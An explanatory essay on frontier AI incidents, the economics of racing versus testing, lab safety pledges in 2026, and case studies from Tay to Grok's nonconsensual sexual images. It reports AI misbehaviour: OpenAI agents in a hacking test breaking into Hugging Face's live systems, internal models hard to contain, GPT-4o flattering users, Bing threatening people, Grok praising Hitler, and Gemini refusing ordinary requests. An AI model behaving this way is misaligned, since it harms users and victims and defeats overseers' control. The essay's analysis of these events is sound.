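# Speed, safety and the cost of incidents in frontier AI development

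## What is an AI incident, and how can it cost the developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies gain users and investment by releasing a strong model before their rivals do. Hundreds of millions of people then use the models, and some of that use ends in harm, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or an agent (a model that acts on other software by itself) deletes a company's data. The developer may bear part of the cost through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, and the people harmed bear the rest. A company has much more reason to slow down and test when it expects to pay for its failures than when it expects others to.

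According to PolicyRisk's summary of SB 53, a California law from September 2025, a frontier model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $500 million a year.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. At the end of May 2026, for example, attackers reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. The case is number 1510 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that its editors build mostly from news reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly digest by one of those editors, includes it.

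Meta both built that bot and ran it. Often, though, one company develops a system and another, called the deployer, puts it to use. In February 2026 an unknown attacker reportedly exploited an automated workflow at Cline, which makes coding tools, and published an unauthorised version of its software. The workflow ran on Anthropic's Claude, so Anthropic was the developer and Cline was the deployer. It isn't obvious which of them a harmed customer should be angry with.

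Experts disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm but didn't, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that result in actual harm. California's category of "critical safety incident" is far narrower than either. It covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it almost certainly excludes the theft of Instagram accounts.

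A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In February 2026, a sepsis alert, reportedly AI-generated, prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient. The fluids may have been dangerous for the patient, and a clinician stepped in. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts. A robot that detects its own odd movement and shuts down usually doesn't. The rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it also means the database includes few cases in which a developer's safeguards worked.

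A warning shot is an incident of limited harm that people take as evidence of larger harm to come. The obvious recent candidate is from July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills reportedly broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether an event is a warning shot depends as much on its audience as on the event itself. A legislator may take such a break-in as a sign of worse to come, even if an engineer attributes it to a badly sealed test environment.

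### The path from failure to cost

Harm from an AI failure costs the developer money only when users, customers, investors, insurers, courts or governments react to it. Before they react, someone has to detect the failure, news of it has to reach the public or at least somebody with power over the company, and someone has to assign blame.

Some incidents do have consequences for the developer. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving, regulators in several states investigated, and the rest of the sector pulled back. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this response to the structure of the industry, in which a few corporations run identifiable fleets under government permits, so regulators know which company to contact.

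An incident may not lead to a cost for the developer if outsiders never detect it, as can happen with a fault inside a company's own test environment. The public record contains little about such faults. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to sort the entries of the AI Incident Database, only 2% of incidents date from before a system's deployment. This is partly because the database's editors normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, so the figure doesn't measure how often things go wrong in a lab.

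Many detected failures never make the news. Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where anyone can check this, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the press-based AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents a month, presumably in part because many collisions were too minor for a newspaper. The database also barely tracked the rises and falls in the official count (a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Its reports of self-driving incidents came an average of 170 days after the events.

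A developer may also report a failure only to the government. Under SB 53, frontier developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). But the law doesn't require anyone to publish these reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*), so the state can react while customers and investors know nothing. Developers also have a motive for silence. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, told a US government workshop that companies need a catalogue of their accidents to build better products, but that the same catalogue matters in product liability, the law that makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product. McGregor (2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*)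 gives this as the reason collecting accident data is "politically challenging".

Of the steps between an incident and a cost to the developer, assigning blame is probably the most likely to fail. The developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*. Fake images, voices and videos explain much of this, since tools that generate them account for around half of all reported incidents. A victim of a voice-cloning scam usually doesn't know which program made the voice, and there might be no company behind it. Strangers have copied the code of popular deepfake tools thousands of times, and no regulator can recall it. Grok's sexualised images were an exception, because anyone could trace them to xAI. The developer can also go unidentified when a lawyer submits invented citations without disclosing the tool. The court can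 sanction the lawyer, but the database's editors may not guess who the developer was.

Sometimes an AI is suspected of causing an incident, but its role has not been proven. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download shared code, with malicious packages. The registry suspended new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Researchers linked the flood to OpenAI agents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Software developers* page, OpenAI confirmed use of the platform but had not verified the claim about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that an AI had written the packages.

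An AI incident can draw little reaction even when everyone knows who built the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that many cases in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none. The strongest calls for new laws came after incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a recorded response, but the editors of the incident records began tagging responses only in 2023, and they count only public acknowledgements from the company or person allegedly responsible. A quiet repair or a private settlement would not show up. The study is therefore good evidence that identifying those responsible isn't enough to bring a response, but weak evidence of how often they avoid consequences.

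### Private and external cost

Suppose a faulty support bot lets thieves into 10,000 accounts, and each owner loses $300 in money and time, or $3 million altogether. The developer spends $200,000 on repairs and $600,000 on refunds to the 2,000 owners who manage to prove what happened. The total harm is $3.2 million. The developer pays $800,000 of that, which is its private cost. The other $2.4 million is external cost, which falls on the 8,000 owners who aren't refunded.

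Suppose $1 million of extra testing would have caught the fault. The testing would be worthwhile overall, since it would prevent $3.2 million of harm, but it would cost the developer $200,000 more than the incident does. The developer would have to expect about 2,700 refunds, rather than 2,000, to recover the cost of the testing. If nobody traced the thefts to the bot, the developer would refund nothing and might not learn of the fault.

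Customers can change this calculation even if the victims get no money back. If the news drives away buyers who would have brought in $500,000 of profit, the developer stands to lose $1.3 million in total, and the test becomes worth buying. The lost profit affects the developer's decision exactly as refunds would. The reactions of users and investors therefore matter even where no court orders compensation.

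The RubyGems incident had external costs no matter who sent the packages. The registry cleaned up, and programmers who wanted to join it had to wait.

### What the public records count

The AI Incident Database added 101 entries in August to October 2025, 108 in November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in February to April 2026, and 148 in May to July 2026 (numbers 1471 to 1618). Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

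Other totals are much larger because they count different things. By May 2026 the same database held 6,173 reports, but these are source documents, and a single incident can have dozens. The OECD's monitor, which collects news articles automatically, showed about 17,000 "incidents and hazards". One was a study that harmed nobody, in which AI agents developed their own shorthand inside a simulation. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention.

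Among incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most frequently reported, MIT's tracker links 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, the two highest shares. The tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't a second, independent count.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies by safety

Those two percentages are not enough to rank OpenAI below other developers, partly because half of the incidents have no known developer. If those developers were identified, the order might change completely.

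What gets into the database depends on press coverage and on the editors' own research habits. A journalist is more likely to write up a mistake by ChatGPT than the same mistake by a product few readers have heard of, and the editors warn that prominent companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented. The rise from 109 to 148 entries doesn't necessarily mean that the spring was more dangerous, because at least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, where Atherton noticed fake videos around an election and then worked backwards through the local press. Other entries were added long after the incidents they describe. One concerns earthquake warnings that Google's Android system failed to send in February 2023. The February to April batch also includes Croatian and Bulgarian scam advertisements from 2023 and 2024, which Atherton found in searches of Balkan news.

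An entry is also an allegation. The editors record what sources claim and don't judge whether it is true, so a lawsuit that later fails can count as much as an admitted fault. About half of the incidents involve intentional harm, where the developer's role can range from negligence to selling an ordinary tool to a criminal. Weighting the entries by severity would help if people could agree on how severe each one is, but a very small test suggests they may not. Two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

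The largest problem with ranking developers by incident count is that the count depends on the number of users. OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in 2023, just after it released ChatGPT to the public, and would have done so even if the model had been as safe as any other. A ranking should therefore compare harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They estimate that such failures rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, harming more people or at least putting them at risk. But conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third.

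These figures are rough. They extrapolate from OpenAI's published data to every other chatbot, and the researchers' own model gives only a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew. Still, the AI Incident Database held just twelve matching entries for 2025, a few of which covered many conversations at once. Even careful analysis of twelve entries would not reveal which company's chatbot handles suicidal users best, but the companies hold data that could. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Google had released no comparable figure for its chatbot Gemini by May 2026.

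## Why would a developer move faster than it thinks safe?

A developer with a finished model can nearly always test it for another month. If only money mattered, the extra month would be worth taking when

*fall in the probability of an incident × private loss from the incident > earnings lost by waiting*

The private loss is the developer's private cost plus whatever it loses in customers and market value.

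Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about $5.7 billion a month. If a month's delay lost the company 5% of one month's revenue, about $283 million, and the extra testing lowered the probability of a serious incident by one percentage point, its own loss from an incident would have to exceed about $28 billion for the delay to pay for itself. Damages alone would probably not reach that amount, given the limits on what courts can make a developer pay, but a fall in the company's value might. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, as Quartz reported, and 3% of that is about $29 billion.

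The 5% and the one point are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the extra month lowered the risk by ten points, a private loss of $2.8 billion would be enough. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a company with fewer customers needs less computing to serve them. If serving those customers would have used up half of the lost revenue, the threshold for the original one-point reduction falls to $14 billion. A developer that has rented its chips in advance saves less, since it pays for them either way. But if customers sign with a rival for a year instead of returning after a month, a 5% loss comes to $3.4 billion and the threshold rises to $340 billion, more than a third of Anthropic's May valuation.

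The formula leaves out external cost. If the incident would do $100 billion of damage and the developer would bear $20 billion of it, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the world but only $200 million to the developer. Waiting would cost the developer $283 million, so a developer that follows the formula releases the model, even though it may believe it should wait.

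Rivals make waiting even less attractive. A developer that waits loses more earnings because its customers can go elsewhere, and its waiting may do less to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, the total risk is nearly 10%. If one lab stops work altogether, the risk falls only to about 8%, and it may not fall at all if that lab's customers and researchers move to the other four and speed them up. So a person can think the overall danger is intolerable and keep building without contradicting themselves.

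### A race with one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such reasoning could go when *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

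A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

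The number of teams matters because of that 1/*n*. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has little to fear from making its own AI riskier, but skimping on safety still gives it as large an advantage as it would with few rivals.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, and its safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only to stay in front. Its safety level is then its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a tiny lead takes hardly any precautions.

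Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2, so that capability can count for twice as much as corner-cutting:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

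In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the model's creators. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are competing.

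The American labs look uncomfortably like the right-hand column. They publish benchmark scores, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the labs as rarely more than a few months apart. But the percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one finish line and no customers, courts or governments, whereas real labs release something every few months and can lose buyers over a bad release. I think one result, which the delay formula misses, does safely carry over to any close race. Teams in the model cut corners even though the team that causes the disaster suffers it as fully as anyone else.

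### A race that can be made safer

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They consider a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead, and acknowledge that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clear, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh the head start. If that is true of AI, developers are under much less pressure to hurry.

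They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and buyers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they do.

Their argument rests on a game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. A company does best to be careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

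Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will be careful. The developer's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless, and *d* if both are careless.

In an invented example, two rival companies each get 8 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each company gains 2 by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and get 4 instead of 8. Now suppose fines and lost customers reduce the payoff for being careless alone from 10 to 7. Being careful becomes the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If the payoff when both are careless also falls from 4 to 3, that threshold drops to one-half. Penalties therefore reduce how much rivals need to trust each other for being careful to be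 the better choice.

Askell and colleagues argue that trust comes partly from openness, since a company that shows what it is doing gives others a reason to reciprocate. This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. An inspector could report on a lab's safeguards without revealing how strong its next model will be.

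### Rules that depend on rivals

Developers have made provisions for competitive pressure in their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

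Anthropic went further in loosening its rules. It had pledged to halt development if its safeguards fell behind, but had retreated from that pledge by June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing down, but it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

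A clause that lets a company relax its safety rules when a rival cheats can be a loophole, but it also makes the rules easier to adopt, because the company loses less by being careful. The rival also has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to follow. This kind of conditional cooperation often does well in repeated games.

These conditional promises depend on knowing what rivals have done, but a lab can't easily see another lab's safeguards. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. One company that is careless, or only looks careless, could release everyone else from their promises. A pause that depends on verified pauses elsewhere may also never begin, since each lab can wait for the others.

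Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race that they now cite as a constraint. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that he told Axios the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His complaint is fair about the industry as a whole, although the game-theoretic argument also supports a law that binds everyone, and some companies now ask for one.

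### Testing time and dissent among staff

If competition weakens safety work, the effect is likely to show in testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its latest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. A faster test isn't necessarily worse, but some dangerous abilities emerge only after people have experimented with a model for weeks.

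The same newspaper reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Because the facts are in dispute, the episode is poor evidence about OpenAI's caution.

Employees have described the risk more bluntly than any framework. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) names him as Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend), said that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at above 10% within ten years. His figure is a personal judgement that nobody can test, but he gave it while working for a company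 that builds the technology. This fits the example of the five labs, since he could believe both that the danger is serious and that his own lab's departure would barely reduce it.

Two months later, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that the doubts had spread well beyond one resignation, and that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

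The report gives no figure for "many", and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The report is also evidence of restraint, because the companies were holding these models back. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would change the race more than end it, because a lab that withholds a model from customers loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic itself pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

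### The chief executives call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Amodei published an essay in the morning, and Elon Musk, who runs the former xAI, agreed an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

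In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he urged every lab to treat as its own incident. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first on its own, by giving outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Labs in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and eventually there would be an agreement with authoritarian governments.

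Anthropic was thus willing to act alone on embedded evaluators, a step that would lose it little of its lead. This is roughly what the game between two companies would predict. The step is still useful because embedded evaluators could give rivals the evidence they need to trust one another. Slowing down would lose Anthropic more of its lead, and Amodei argued that American companies can slow by no more than their lead over China.

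An agreement to slow down also raises a legal problem, because antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Askell and colleagues had argued that companies could cooperate on safety while still competing in research. That argument works for shared safety standards but less well for a limit on the pace of progress, which directly restricts competition in research.

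Other critics doubted the motive behind the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He saw this as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was a bid to capture regulators or an election stunt.

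In November, OpenAI began its own embedded assessments with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this set it back against competitors, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has since asked for shared limits, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

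Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the delay eventually costs Anthropic 5% of six weeks' revenue, as assumed earlier, the company will lose about $390 million. A company that cared only about the next quarter would probably not have accepted that loss. However, the severity of the 18,000 issues is unknown, so the count doesn't show how far the probability of an incident fell.

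Anthropic's other new promise is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the gap to pressure from investors and the race. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic might extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The gap between 14 days and 60 is probably the clearest published measure of how much faster a developer moves than its chief executive recommends.

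### The case for moving quickly

Caution is sometimes an advantage, though the argument so far treats it only as a disadvantage. Buyers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one, and a company that avoids a scandal keeps its reputation. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands to remove safeguards, according to Axios reporting cited by Atlas Daily. But that dispute was public, whereas customers can't see how many weeks a lab spent on testing, so they can hardly reward it for that time.

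According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts may call Anthropic slow if OpenAI releases something better, or the market may pay a premium for Anthropic's caution.

Recruitment may be a stronger channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, which he calls a race to the top. Amodei has a strong interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and know more than customers do about what happens inside a lab.

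Delay can also hurt people. In the earlier example, a month of testing reduced expected harm to the world by $1 billion. If users would have gained $1.5 billion from the model in that month, beyond what they paid, the wait did more harm than good. Amodei has a personal reason to take such losses seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is much weaker when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, because delaying a release mostly postpones its benefits.

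The value of a pause depends on how the developer uses it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about those dangers from today's models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

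Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up everybody. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best available practices are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can lead by example from second place, though less forcefully.

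## What did the controversies from Tay to Grok have in common?

Whether an extra month of testing is worthwhile for a developer depends on what the developer would lose if the release went wrong. In five well-known controversies before the Grok image scandal, that loss was usually small.

| | What failed | Had anyone foreseen it? | Time from release to fix | Lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, March 2016) | Twitter users got a chatbot to post racist messages | Microsoft had prepared for abuse, but not for this kind | Offline in under a day | Microsoft gave up the product |
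| Bing's chatbot (Microsoft, February 2023) | It insulted and threatened people in long conversations | Trial users had complained months earlier | Ten days | Almost none |
| Gemini's images (Google, February 2024) | It drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people | Google had foreseen the opposite fault | Three weeks to a pause, nearly seven months to a repair | Half a year without pictures of people |
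| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, April 2025) | It flattered users and praised bad ideas | Some testers felt that something was off | Four days | Little from the update itself, though the model's flattery later came up in lawsuits |
| Grok's posts (xAI, July 2025) | It praised Hitler | Grok had already misbehaved after a change in May | 16 hours | None that outsiders could see |

The last column leaves out customers who quietly stayed away, because nobody outside the companies could count them.

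### Before the image scandal

Tay was a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users discovered that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and it soon posted racist abuse. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. Tay was an experiment with no paying customers, so Microsoft could shut it down at almost no cost.

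Microsoft had more at stake with Bing's chatbot, which it hoped would win search users from Google. The chatbot urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife and threatened other users. People in an earlier trial had posted about similar behaviour on Microsoft's support forum, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft against rushing. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, because the chatbot mostly went wrong in long ones, but began loosening the limit within days. Bing passed 100 million daily users a month after the launch. Google may have lost more than Microsoft did, since Alphabet's share price fell after Bard, Google's hurried response to Bing, got a fact wrong in an advertisement.

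A year later, Google's image generator failed because of a safeguard. Earlier image generators had tended to draw doctors and executives as white men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Gemini did this even where it made no sense, as with German soldiers in 1943, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained that the tuning had not accounted for cases where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and took six months to bring the feature back.

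OpenAI published a detailed account of what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o. The company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users often reward agreement. The new version praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Some expert testers had reported before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked fine, the users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it released the update. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version.

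Grok had two public failures within two months. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. In July, under new instructions not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, Grok began to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok echo extreme posts by X users. xAI either did not carry out the review it had promised in May or missed the danger when it did.

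The July posts didn't slow xAI down. It released its next model, Grok 4, a day later, and within a week the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Negotiations had presumably begun long before the posts, but the Pentagon didn't call them off.

### How Grok came to undress real people

xAI had a more specific warning before the image scandal. In August 2025 it gave Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, a "spicy" mode. A reporter at The Verge tried it and got a topless video of Taylor Swift, although she had not asked for nudity.

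Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). X, Musk's social network, had built the editor into its site. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could therefore take an ordinary photo from somebody's post, have Grok sexualise it and share the result on the same network. A user could do all of this by typing one sentence as a public reply to the victim, whereas users of older "nudify" tools had to find the tool, upload a photo and then find an audience.

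Many of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in eleven days around the new year, and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate of 23,000 rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. Some of the pictures may also not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but the problem would still be large after any plausible correction.

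Vergnolle also examined what X had done to prevent this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. None of the three reports X had published mentioned Grok, although Grok was part of the site. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and minors' own access to the platform, which don't protect a child whose photo an adult has uploaded.

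xAI's safety team was also tiny. Internal documents reported by The Washington Post suggest that two or three people at the company worked on preventing major harms for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or nearly 28 million for each member of a team of three. Headcount is a crude measure, since X had its own moderators and much safety work is automated. But three people could hardly have tested an image editor properly before it was released across X.

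### A paywall and other partial fixes

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image features on its network to paying subscribers, but the standalone Grok app remained free to use. A spokesman for the British prime minister complained that X had simply turned making unlawful images into a premium service. The paywall probably reduced the number of images, and it linked each request to a payment card, which would deter some people. But it didn't change which images Grok would generate. Virginia alleges that subscribers could still produce abusive images after the change.

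Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. A few days later xAI announced stricter limits for all users, including subscribers. It restricted photo editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X gave them assurances.

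The limits did not work reliably. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when the user said explicitly that those people had not consented. Its reporters got such pictures from 45 of their first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or similar requests, which shows that refusing was already feasible. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November.

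A bipartisan group of at least 30 attorneys general from US states and territories had called on xAI to take more thorough steps, by removing the existing images and letting every X user decide whether Grok may edit their pictures. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* summarises their letter. Such an opt-out would protect people even when Grok misjudges a request, because Grok wouldn't have to decide whether the picture was sexual.

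### The investigations after eleven months

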